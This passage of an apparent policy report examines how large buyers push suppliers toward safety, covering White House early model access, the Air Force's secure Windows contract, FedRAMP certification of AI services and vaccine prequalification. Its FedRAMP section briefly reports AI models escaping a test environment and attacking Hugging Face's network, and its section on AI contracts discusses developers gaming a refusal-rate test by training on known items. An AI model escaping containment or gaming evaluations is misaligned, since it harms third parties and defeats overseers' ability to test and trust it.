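While the Pentagon was asking for models soon after release, the White House began asking for access before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the order and Trump's national security memorandum as a move towards guardrails, including protection against releasing models with undetected flaws.

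On 12 June the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, reports that in the meantime more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to let Anthropic release its model. They cited foreign competition and the need to patch weaknesses in computer networks. The need for patches is a safety argument for fast release, because defenders can't use a model that the government is holding back.

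Export controls are law, not a purchase requirement, so Anthropic's withdrawal is not evidence about the influence of buyers. OpenAI's decision to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. The government had only asked it to do so, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and was also selling to the Pentagon. Lawfare's analysis describes the whole arrangement as licensing in practice.

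*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret. Lawmakers called the approach "ad-hoc". Tucker also reports that large technology companies were proposing ideas to keep their federal contracts, which suggests that a buyer can lead developers to do more safety work as well as to rush. But outsiders can't judge the measures while they remain secret, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

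Early access could ease the Pentagon's shortage of time. If the government's evaluators received a model 30 days before its release and shared their results, the department would have up to 60 days of testing before its deadline instead of 30. The results would stay valid only if the developer left the model largely unchanged until its release. The developer would therefore have to finish the model a month earlier or release it a month later, and only the later release would give its own testers more time.

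## Software: buyers who asked for security

Large buyers can also ask for safer products. In 2004 the US Air Force used a contract worth about $500 million to get a more secure set-up of Microsoft Windows, and it could check the result by scanning its computers. In the 2020s the White House told agencies to collect signed forms in which their software suppliers described how they develop their products, but the agencies mostly had to take the suppliers' word for it.

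### The Air Force contract

In the early 2000s the Air Force was spending more on fixing flaws in Microsoft's software and cleaning up after attacks than on buying the software, according to Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010). In 2003 testers from the National Security Agency broke into the Air Force's network. Zetter (2009) reports in *Microsoft Offers Secure Windows … But Only to the Government* that more than two-thirds of their intrusions worked because of badly configured software. Windows had thousands of security settings, but Microsoft usually shipped it with them switched off.

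The Air Force's chief information officer, John Gilligan, made security a condition of a much larger purchase. He merged 38 software contracts and nine support contracts into two, according to SC Media's *How to cut patchwork… and save a cool $100m*. Microsoft (2004) announced the deal that November, with Dell supplying more than 525,000 licences for Windows and Office. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, later told the Senate that dozens of other customers had asked Microsoft for safer configurations, and that Microsoft had refused them or told them to pay for consultants (Paller (2009), in *Cyber Security*).

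Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft resisted. Nextgov's columnist, a colleague of Paller's, wrote that the company's Washington staff resisted for nearly three years, until Gilligan met Steve Ballmer, the chief executive. Zetter, who interviewed Gilligan, wrote that Microsoft agreed quickly. SC Media dates the talks with Ballmer to the summer of 2003, so nearly three years is probably an exaggeration.

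The Air Force's configuration fixed more than 600 settings, including longer passwords that expired every 60 days. *Air Force Progress in Implementing Standard Desktop Configurations* (Heitkamp, 2007), a set of slides by an Air Force official, also lists a firewall that was turned on and a lack of administrator rights for ordinary users, which makes it harder for a malicious program to install itself. Computer makers loaded the configuration before delivery, and Microsoft agreed to test each security patch on it before releasing the patch. JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers, by contrast, contained no requirement that anyone could check.

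The Air Force enforced the settings through a policy called "comply or do not connect", which barred computers without them from the network. By April 2007, more than 425,000 of its 510,198 computers, about 83%, had the settings. Units had asked for 197 exceptions. The Air Force approved only a few, but these affected more than 50,000 machines. Most conflicts with the settings came from programs that needed administrator rights or wrote to restricted parts of Windows.

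### What it cost and saved

The configuration was part of a five-year, $70 million services contract with Microsoft, according to Orton's *AETC begins to implement the Air Force's Standard Desktop* (2006). The Air Force also spent two years testing its applications against the new settings and had to change some of its own software.

Gilligan estimated the saving on licences at about $100 million over the life of the agreement. It came from merging contracts and buying one standard product, so buying a standard but insecure version of Windows might have saved just as much. Nextgov reports a further saving of $100 million a year from simpler patching and administration. These estimates come from people who ran the project or campaigned for others to copy it.

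The time needed to install an urgent patch fell from 57 days to 72 hours. The single configuration explains only part of the drop. Staff no longer had to test every patch against hundreds of different set-ups, but the Air Force was also automating the work. Its next chief information officer, Lieutenant General Michael Peterson, blamed the 57 days on having to patch each workstation by hand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Every Second Counts*.

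The evidence on attacks is weaker. Zetter reports that Gilligan said the configuration blocked 85% of them. In Paller's testimony, 85% was the goal Gilligan set before the work began. The goal may well have turned into a result as people retold the story.

### Whether other customers gained

Zetter's headline implied that Microsoft was keeping a safer Windows for the government, and the company objected. "This is just not true," Adegbite (2009) wrote in *IRL*, a post on Microsoft's security blog. He said anyone could download the guides and lock down Windows in the same way. The security specialist Bruce Schneier published a similar reply from Roger Grimes, a Microsoft security architect, in *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*. Grimes said the Air Force used the same Windows as everyone else and had hired Microsoft to help with the settings, as any company could.

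The contract produced a tested combination of settings for Windows XP but did not change its code. Other organizations could copy the settings and benefit from Microsoft's patch tests, which could save a large company with its own technical staff a lot of work. A family buying a computer in a shop still got the usual settings, and few families would have changed hundreds of them by hand.

Paller told the Senate that the contract had also led Microsoft to build security into products for many other buyers. Microsoft had said it would share what it learned with its product teams, but it didn't answer when Zetter asked whether any of the configuration had reached consumer versions. The next version of Windows, Vista, limited administrator privileges. But Microsoft had a reputation for insecure software and was losing customers to Unix, so it had good reason to make that change even without the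 Air Force contract.

Like the Air Force, the Energy Department had also tried this. In September 2003 it signed a contract requiring Oracle to deliver its database software in a secure configuration that other organizations could also order, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal*.

### The same settings for every agency

In March 2007 the White House budget office told all agencies using Windows XP or moving to Vista to adopt a common security configuration (Johnson, 2007, *Implementation of Commonly Accepted Security Configurations for Windows Operating Systems*). The XP settings came from the Air Force's work. The first full version of the configuration, called the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, had 674 settings for the two systems.

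The budget office also drafted contract language for other software companies. *Ensuring New Acquisitions Include Common Security Configurations* (Evans and Denett, 2007) required suppliers to certify that their programs worked on the configuration, and required programs for ordinary users to run without administrator rights. This could have had more spillover than the original deal, because a company whose program needed those rights would have to rewrite it and would probably sell the new version to everyone. But GAO's *Information Security* (2010) found that only eight of the 24 major agencies had fully put the language into their contracts. Paller had told the Senate that most contractors ignore a security requirement unless it appears in their own contract.

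Agencies checked their computers with scanning tools. Radack and Scarfone (2008), in *Federal Desktop Core Configuration (FDCC)*, explain that these tools compare a machine's settings with the official list and report any differences. Independent laboratories tested the tools first, but some tools still produced errors, and some marked a setting as wrong when an agency had made it stricter than required.

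Even imperfect scans were useful because the agencies' own reports were unreliable. At the Interior Department, the inspector general found that computers had only 68% of the required settings on average, which differed from what the department had told GAO. The inspector general also found 323 deviations that no one had properly documented and approved. At three other agencies, scans by the General Services Administration showed that more of the policy was in place than the agencies had reported. Agencies had erred in both directions, which suggests that some didn't know the state of their own machines.

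By September 2009, 19 months after the deadline, none of the 24 agencies had applied every setting to every computer. Some settings had stopped network printers from working or blocked legitimate government websites. Agencies kept exceptions for such cases, and 21 of the 23 that listed their exceptions had one for the encryption rule.

Officials at two agencies said the configuration had protected their computers from recent malicious code. But the budget office had not asked anyone to measure whether it reduced attacks or costs, so the office could count correct settings without knowing how much they improved security. A list of settings also goes out of date. The change log of the configuration's successor, NIST's *United States Government Configuration Baseline*, ends in January 2017 and mentions no version of Windows newer than Windows 7.

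### The signed form

The attestation requirement goes back to an executive order of May 2021. The order followed the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a routine software update that government agencies installed. Scanning the settings on an agency's computers would not have revealed the code, because the intruders had tampered with the update before it arrived. The government therefore had good reason to ask how suppliers develop their software.

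In September 2022 the budget office told agencies to collect a statement from each supplier that it followed certain secure development practices from a framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the budget office released the common form on 11 March 2024, almost three years after the order. A week later, CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024) announced a website for submitting it. Agencies then had three months to collect forms for critical software and six months for the rest, according to Mondaq's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms*. A supplier that couldn't sign yet could submit a plan for meeting the requirements.

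A supplier's promises covered only code it had developed itself, and some were loosely worded. For example, the supplier had to keep records of where its components came from "to the greatest extent feasible". A critic quoted by ReversingLabs, a company that sells software security tools, expected suppliers to read such phrases in their own favour. A supplier can face legal penalties for a false statement on a form it signs for the government, but it is hard to prove that it could feasibly have done more.

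On 23 January 2026 the budget office's director, Russell Vought, withdrew the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form.

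Vought did not report how many suppliers had signed, how many had offered a plan instead, or whether the signers' software had fewer flaws. His memo supports the word "unproven" only in the sense that it cites no evidence either way. Because many suppliers may have signed without changing anything, a useful study would compare those that had to improve their practices before signing with similar companies that sell nothing to the government.

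SAFECode is an industry group that promotes secure software development. Its director, Steve Lipner, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the attestation form was not "especially burdensome", since any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. Such a company would have had to complete the paperwork but not improve its security. The form could have changed more at companies with weak security, though they would also have found it harder to sign honestly.

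Lipner still thought the form was worth keeping. It gave suppliers one set of practices to follow for the whole government, and agencies didn't have to use scarce experts to write their own requirements. If each agency now asks for something different, suppliers may spend more time on paperwork than before. This is a strong objection to Vought's claim about the burden because it comes from the industry that had to do the work.

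The requirement may have lost some of its effect before January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the federal purchasing rules, and many in the industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the whole policy. A supplier that expects a requirement to disappear has little reason to rebuild its development process to meet it.

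### Component lists

Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Most programs contain code from many other sources. Suppose an agency uses 400 products and researchers find a serious flaw in a common component. With up-to-date lists, the agency might find within an hour that 30 of the products contain that component, instead of having to ask 400 suppliers and wait for their replies.

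A component list is easier to check than a statement about how a company works, because a buyer can scan the delivered software for components that the supplier left off the list. But an accurate list can describe a very insecure product, so the list is useful only if someone acts on it.

Vought left these lists optional too. Agencies may require a supplier by contract to provide a current list on request. For a cloud platform, he told them to ask for a list of the software actually running. The buyer usually can't scan that software because it runs on the supplier's computers, so the list is another statement the buyer has to trust.

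### Security logs after the 2023 breach

In July 2023 Microsoft revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into email accounts at 25 organizations, including the State and Commerce departments. The hackers had access for a month before a federal agency noticed unusual activity in its audit logs, which record who opened what and when (Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*). Microsoft had been charging customers extra for logs that could reveal such an attack. After criticism, the company said it would provide them for free (SC Media's *Microsoft finally expands free logging to all federal clients*).

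After a six-month pilot, Microsoft made the logs available in early 2024 to all federal agencies using its audit service, regardless of licence. According to CISA, it switched them on automatically and raised the default retention period from 90 days to 180. An agency that discovers an intruder four months after the first break-in can now look up the record of that break-in, which would have been deleted under the old default.

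The budget office had already ordered agencies, through memo M-21-31, to keep better logs, but the order bound only the agencies, and Microsoft could go on charging for the data they needed. Microsoft dropped the charge after a public embarrassment involving the commerce secretary's email account, so the change is better evidence for the effect of bad publicity than of purchasing rules. But a contract could easily have required free logs, since a customer can open its account and check whether they are there.

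### A test and a promise in AI contracts

An agency can test whether an AI model refuses too many legitimate requests. The Pentagon's draft wording for OpenAI, "minimal refusal rates", included no number, but a buyer could set one. The agency could give the model 300 requests chosen at random from its analysts' permitted work. If the model answers them all, the agency can be about 95% confident that the model would refuse fewer than 1% of similar requests. The agency would also need to test requests that the model should decline, because otherwise a developer could pass by removing the safeguards.

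This test is weaker than a scan of Windows. The scan checked directly for what the Air Force wanted, such as a certain password length, so it didn't matter that Microsoft knew the checks in advance. The 300 requests are only a sample of what the agency wants, and a developer that has seen them can train its model to answer those 300 while improving very little on others. The agency would have to keep its current set secret and draw a new one for each version of the model. It could still give the developer an old set to run before each release, much as Microsoft tested its patches on the Air Force's configuration, so that officials would find fewer surprises when a new model arrived.

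Testing Google's public models can't establish that the company is keeping its promise never to train them on the Pentagon's data. The training takes place on Google's computers, and a model trained on that data might behave just like one that wasn't. An agency could plant invented phrases in some of its documents and later check whether the public model can complete them. A match would be strong evidence that Google broke its promise, but the absence of a match would mean little, because models don't memorize most of their training data.

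To check the promise properly, the buyer would need the right to inspect the developer's training records, and experts who could understand them. Without these, the buyer depends on the developer's honesty and the threat of legal action. The General Services Administration's clause requires contractors to report material violations, but this helps only if they notice and admit them.

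## Cloud services: certification as a condition of sale

For cloud services, which run on the supplier's own computers, US agencies can check a supplier's security promises. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the White House budget office set up in 2011, an outside firm examines the supplier's security and agencies can read the results. Agencies are supposed to use only services that have passed. FedRAMP is therefore a much stronger purchase requirement than a signed form, because a supplier that fails loses the sale.

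### How a service qualifies

FedRAMP traditionally sorts services into Low, Moderate and High by how much damage a breach could do. Each level has a list of controls, which are security measures such as encrypting data or scanning for known flaws. The lists published in 2023 had 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*.

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual route. The supplier finds an agency willing to sponsor it, documents how it meets each control, and hires an assessor to test the service. The sponsoring agency reviews the assessor's report and issues its own authorization to operate. FedRAMP's staff then check the file and list the service on a public marketplace. Other agencies can rely on the same file, though each still makes its own decision. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" to distinguish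 it from the agencies' authorizations.

FedRAMP approval is attractive mainly because agencies can reuse it. By April 2023, FedRAMP had approved 300 services. The 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations for them, compared with 926 in July 2019. The 2023 total averages almost five authorizations per service.

After approval, the supplier has to keep sending agencies security reports, such as scan results, and the agencies have to review them. Agencies do this continuous monitoring unevenly. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found full monitoring for only three of the eight, though the sample is too small to represent the whole government. The Department of Veterans Affairs could not show that it had collected or reviewed the audit logs for either of its systems. Agencies have also ignored the basic requirement to use the approval programme.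 In GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of 24 agencies admitted that they did not always use it. Nine agencies were still using unapproved services in early fiscal year 2023.

### The price of entry

Eight suppliers told GAO they had each spent an estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million on getting approved. The figures are hard to compare because suppliers counted different things. One supplier's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million included staff and infrastructure changes. Agencies estimated their own costs at $12,000 to $706,000 for each service they sponsored. Several suppliers struggled to find a sponsor because agencies that wanted the product did not want to pay for reviewing it.

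OpenAI takes in $3.7 million in less than an hour, so the cost won't keep a frontier developer out, though it does exclude smaller companies. In a 2026 review of cloud purchasing, GAO reported that 11 of 15 agencies had been unable to buy a service, or had waited much longer for it, because the vendor couldn't or wouldn't go through FedRAMP. The housing department had to restart one purchase when its vendor gave up an existing approval as too expensive to maintain. Less than 1% of commercially available cloud services are approved. FedRAMP therefore affects which companies sell to the government at least as much as how well they protect their products.

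### One product or two

Eight of the suppliers GAO questioned called the technical changes expensive and slow. Several had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them, and two had to change how they encrypted data. If a supplier makes such a change to its shared product, all its customers benefit. But four suppliers were running functions such as vulnerability management twice, once for commercial customers and once in a separate federal environment, and improvements made only in the federal environment may never reach other customers. GAO doesn't report how many suppliers improved their shared product, so it is unclear how much other customers benefited.

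Google sells the government much the same cloud that companies use, but OpenAI lists "ChatGPT FedRAMP" and "OpenAI API FedRAMP" as separate offerings, and their features have lagged behind those of the commercial versions. When OpenAI (2026) announced its approval in April, it promised to work on "narrowing the gap between FedRAMP and commercial product experiences". Agencies could already use GPT-5.5, its newest model at the time, but had to wait for Codex Cloud, its service for programming agents.

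The Pentagon also requires its contractors to use cloud products that meet FedRAMP's standards, so a company such as Boeing has to buy a government-grade service for its military work. This is the clearest evidence that certification spreads security practices beyond federal agencies, although the requirement affects only companies that want defence contracts.

GAO's audits cover authorizations, costs and procedures but not break-ins, so they don't establish whether the practices prevent attacks. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into a Microsoft email service that had FedRAMP approval.

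### Microsoft's government cloud

In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of how Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) won approval. GCC High is a more secure version of the company's office software for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. The reporters used internal FedRAMP records and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of whom would not be named.

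The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and began using it. That April, FedRAMP's staff started their own review and asked for diagrams showing where data is encrypted on its way between servers. Microsoft objected that producing them for so many services was too difficult, so the reviewers asked to begin with email alone. The reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft never produced one with the detail they wanted.

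Suppliers hire and pay their own assessors, which gives an assessor a reason not to upset its client. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share privately any doubts they were unwilling to put in a report. According to a former reviewer, both firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its official recommendation and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, says that having suppliers pay assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest if the assessors meet professional standards.

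In October 2023, after 480 hours of work, FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. Microsoft sought help from the Justice Department, whose chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with the company at a meeting that December. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says her hiring had "absolutely no connection" with the review.

A new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, reopened the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024 with a different team. The team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how promptly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal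 would affect "multiple agencies that are already using" the product.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and has since met FedRAMP's conditions. John Bergin, who represented the company in the review, said its diagrams always fell short because FedRAMP had no standard for drawing them. Suppliers can reasonably complain about an unwritten requirement, but FedRAMP did send Microsoft a template, and other large cloud companies satisfied the reviewers. Microsoft also says it never received the 2024 team's findings, which Bergin called "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

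The reviewers certified GCC High without having been able to assess it. ProPublica does not report that anyone broke into the product, so the case doesn't establish that it was insecure. The reviewers had little choice by then, because agencies could use the product throughout the review, and moving a whole department's email and files to another supplier is slow and costly. The Pentagon, by contrast, had rival models to turn to when it excluded Anthropic. A certification requirement therefore constrains a newcomer much more than a supplier that the government already depends on.

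The Justice Department generally bars foreigners from maintaining its systems, but in 2025 it learned from a ProPublica investigation that engineers in China were servicing its Microsoft cloud. Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department did not mention these engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has stopped using them for government systems.

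GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. The White House had asked for more in 2024, when it called for an expert programme that could validate suppliers' claims. Under GSA's approach, agencies must make the hardest judgment themselves, but some don't read the reports they already get.

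### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025, GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Instead of describing hundreds of controls in writing, a supplier reports on a smaller set of Key Security Indicators, each a security outcome it should achieve. The supplier's systems continuously produce machine-readable evidence. GAO reports that FedRAMP aims to validate at least 80% of the requirements automatically.

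Automated checks suit some indicators well. A program could check every storage folder each night and flag any that is not encrypted, whereas an assessor might look at a sample once a year. Automated checks are less suited to an indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) that requires the supplier to keep reviewing how effective its security training is. Software can count the employees who finished a course, but that doesn't show whether they would recognize a fraudulent email.

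FedRAMP has replaced its old levels with classes. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D roughly match the old Low, Moderate and High. Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*, a guide from a company that sells compliance services, says that a Class C supplier needs at least two automated checks for every indicator and six months of past results. Suppliers will still need independent assessments, which must cover every indicator each year from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). They will also have to report some security incidents in as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

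FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new applications under the old route. In *Time for a Change* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects existing approvals under that route to end by the end of 2028.

Approvals have become faster. GSA (2025) reported in August that authorization time had fallen from an average of more than a year to about five weeks. By July FedRAMP had approved a record 114 services that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total. GSA credited the redesign, but only four services had come through the 20x pilot by then, so automation can't explain most of the increase. The five weeks probably cover only FedRAMP's handling of a file, not the supplier's preparation.

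Faster approval may also mean a shallower review. By March 2026 FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. If the staff spent 480 hours on each of 114 services, as they did on GCC High, they would need 54,720 hours, more than two dozen people work in a year. Most services are far simpler than GCC High, but people who had worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it was now little more than a rubber stamp. FedRAMP argues that measured results reveal more about security than a supplier's written description does.

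That is probably true of what the supplier measures. But the supplier builds the automated checks, so someone independent has to confirm that they cover the whole system. The Air Force could scan its own computers, but an agency that uses a cloud service mostly sees what the supplier's tools report.

### AI services go first

In August 2025 FedRAMP moved AI chat services for federal workers to the front of the queue. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions for priority:

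- features that large organizations expect, such as single sign-on
- a guarantee that anything a model learns from a customer's data stays with that customer unless the customer agrees otherwise
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- a place on GSA's schedule
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months

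None of them concerns how a model behaves. AI suppliers also no longer needed a sponsoring agency, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025).

ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, and OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November. On 31 December, GSA still expected the first three AI approvals in January. OpenAI reached Moderate, a higher level than it had first aimed for, on 27 April 2026, about eight months after the priority rules took effect. The process still took less time than the average authorization before the redesign.

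Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gives the position in early November 2026:

| AI service | 20x status | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | Class C, from the pilot | Approved 27 April 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | Class B, from the pilot | Date not given |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Class C, under the final rules | Listed 28 October 2026 |
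| An Anthropic product | In process | No date set |

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, was the first company to earn Class C under the final rules, 58 days after FedRAMP opened applications for it. Nearly 100 products were in process, including Anthropic's. Seven had the new entry-level certificate, which was first issued more than 17 months after GSA announced 20x.

The requirement gave OpenAI's security and engineering teams a target to work toward, and they had to spend time setting up the indicators, collecting evidence and going through rounds of review. But OpenAI would have built much of the security anyway, because companies also want single sign-on and separate storage for their data. The more distinctive result is a government version that OpenAI has to keep on par with the commercial one.

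### What the certificate covers

A FedRAMP certificate covers the cloud service, not the model that runs on it, so OpenAI could add GPT-5.6 to ChatGPT Enterprise under its existing approval. According to the company, federal customers had the model on 10 July 2026, one day after its general release (Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026)). That was well within the Pentagon's 30-day limit, which did not apply to this civilian service, whereas GenAI.mil still lacked the model at the end of August.

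Certifying the hosting separately makes sense because the encryption and login system stay the same when the model changes. FedRAMP has also made updates easier by letting suppliers report significant changes instead of requesting permission. But OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June, two months after the approval, so the certificate can't be evidence that anyone in government had tested that model.

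The certificate covers matters such as who can log in, whether data is encrypted, how quickly the supplier fixes known flaws and when it reports a breach. It does not cover whether the model answers correctly, how often it refuses requests or whether it follows instructions. If an agency's chatbot misstated the income limit for a benefit in one answer out of 20, the service could still keep its certificate. Security and behaviour overlap mainly where a model can take actions, because strict limits on what an account can open also limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do.

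Agencies may assume the certificate covers more than it does. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, told ProPublica that people have for years equated going through FedRAMP with actual security. Agencies buying AI could also assume that a model is reliable because the service that provides it is secure.

In July 2026, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and attacked the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Waterman, FedRAMP's director, responded on 23 July that he didn't want companies with that approach to security "in the federal marketplace". But OpenAI's test environment was probably outside the service that FedRAMP had certified. Later that month, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

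## Pharmaceuticals: buying for quality, price and speed

FedRAMP certifies the service around an AI model but not how the model behaves. International vaccine purchasing uses a certificate for the vaccine itself, and a manufacturer without one can hardly sell to the largest buyer. American hospitals buy many injectable drugs on price alone, and shortages have followed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government paid vaccine makers for speed but left its medicines regulator to decide whether the vaccines were good enough.

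### Prequalified vaccines

UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, is the world's largest buyer of vaccines. In 2022 it bought 2.4 billion doses for 108 countries, enough to reach 45% of the world's children under five, according to UNICEF's *Vaccine Markets* (2023). UNICEF and other aid agencies typically require a vaccine to be "prequalified" by the World Health Organization (WHO), which began prequalifying vaccines in the 1980s to guide UNICEF's purchases.

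A manufacturer first needs approval from a competent national regulator. WHO then reviews the technical file, tests samples and inspects the factory, according to *Regulatory Aspects of Sabin Type 2 Withdrawal From Trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*. WHO also considers whether the vaccine suits the places that will use it, such as clinics with unreliable electricity. The standard process takes nine months, or three if WHO can rely on a trusted regulator's work. WHO has prequalified more than 150 vaccines and keeps checking safety and production reports afterwards, according to *Immunization strategies to prevent malaria in pregnancy*.

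UNICEF gets its influence from its share of one part of the market. In 2009, it and the Pan American Health Organization, which buys for Latin America, purchased vaccines for more than 70% of the children born in developing countries (Gilchrist (2009), in *Pull Mechanisms for Value-Added Technologies for Vaccines*). UNICEF's spending was modest, at about $1.5 billion a year on vaccines before the pandemic, or less than 60 cents a dose. But a company that made the cheap vaccines poor countries used had few other large customers for them. The Pentagon lacks this influence over a frontier AI developer, which can sell much the same model to thousands of companies.

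The best evidence that prequalification identifies better products comes from medicines, which WHO added to the programme in 2001. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* reports that in a 2008 survey, 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. Careful manufacturers were probably more likely to apply and to pass, so the programme may have done more to identify good factories than to improve bad ones. Buyers get better medicine either way, but the requirement served as a target only if manufacturers improved their products to meet it.

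### The heat label

Many vaccines lose strength in heat, and a health worker can't tell a spoiled vial from a good one by looking. A vaccine vial monitor is a small label with a heat-sensitive square inside a circle. The square darkens as the vial's total heat exposure increases, and once it is as dark as the circle, the health worker throws the vial away.

WHO first considered such a label in 1979. PATH, a non-profit that develops health technology, tested early versions in ten countries, but these versions reacted too slowly for the oral polio vaccine, which spoils quickly. Trials of a better version from the company Temptime began in 1990. WHO and PATH then spent five years persuading manufacturers to put it on the polio vaccine for UNICEF's 1996 tender. In 2001 the label became a minimum requirement in all tenders by UNICEF and by Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries.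 WHO made it a critical characteristic for prequalification in 2012, according to slides by the labels' maker, Zebra (2023).

Manufacturers had reasonable objections. They needed a separate labelling system for part of their production, they had to buy the labels from a single supplier, and they worried about liability if a label showed that a shipment had overheated. Gilchrist reports that the labels saved $5 million a year by reducing waste, but none of it went to the vaccine makers. They had to comply if they wanted to bid, and the urgency of the campaign to eradicate polio also made it awkward to refuse.

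The label was a target, not a legal requirement. UNICEF kept buying some vaccines without it when it could find no other supply, and by 2009 at least one major manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, still hadn't put it on all its vaccines for the basic childhood programme. Like the agencies that already depended on Microsoft's government cloud, UNICEF had difficulty enforcing a requirement on a supplier it needed.

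The label had little effect on vaccines sold to other buyers. Rich countries and the Pan American Health Organization didn't ask for it, so manufacturers kept separate stocks for the customers that did. WHO's rules on heat stability affected the vaccine itself. *Tools and approaches to ensure quality of vaccines throughout the cold chain* (Kartoglu and Milstien, 2014) recounts that when WHO tightened its standard for measles vaccine, some of the vaccines in public programmes fell short, but most met the standard soon afterwards. A company that reformulates a vaccine will probably sell the new formula to everyone who buys that vaccine, whereas it can easily print a label for one customer.

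The labels also showed health workers that many vaccines could survive some warmth. Staff had been packing vaccines in so much ice that they often froze, which ruins some types. With the labels, staff could worry less about heat and more about freezing, and in some circumstances they could carry vaccines to remote villages without ice.

### The syringe that was optional

At about the same time, PATH developed another device for the same market, a prefilled syringe called Uniject. It works only once, so nobody can reuse a dirty needle. It also wastes less vaccine than a multi-dose vial, and village health workers can use it with little training. PATH field-tested Uniject in 1995 and 1996 and licensed it to BD, a leading syringe maker.

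UNICEF issued some tenders for vaccines in Uniject but never made the device a general requirement. By 2009 only five manufacturers offered it, four for hepatitis B vaccine and one for tetanus vaccine.

Comparing Uniject with the heat label doesn't isolate the requirement's effect, because the two products differed in other ways. Uniject cost more per dose than a large vial and an ordinary syringe, and at first took up several times as much of a factory's filling capacity. Manufacturers also had competing devices to choose from, but only one heat label. Requiring Uniject might have driven some manufacturers away or raised prices beyond what donors would pay. Still, manufacturers had no financial reason to adopt either product, and most adopted the heat label.

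### Generic injectables and the lowest price

Most American hospitals buy generic drugs through group purchasing organizations, which combine their members' orders to negotiate discounts. The four largest had about 90% of the market for medical supplies by 2018, according to *Drug Shortages* (2019), a study led by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. These buyers are large enough to set terms, and they mostly ask for a low price.

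In 2011, 251 drugs ran short in the United States, and 73% of them were sterile injectables, such as cancer drugs and anaesthetics. Woodcock and Wosinska, who both worked at the FDA, blamed economic incentives. A hospital can't tell whether a vial comes from a well-run factory or a neglected one, so it has no reason to pay more for better manufacturing. A manufacturer that replaces old equipment raises its costs but can't raise its price. Putting off the work saves money until contamination or a breakdown stops production.

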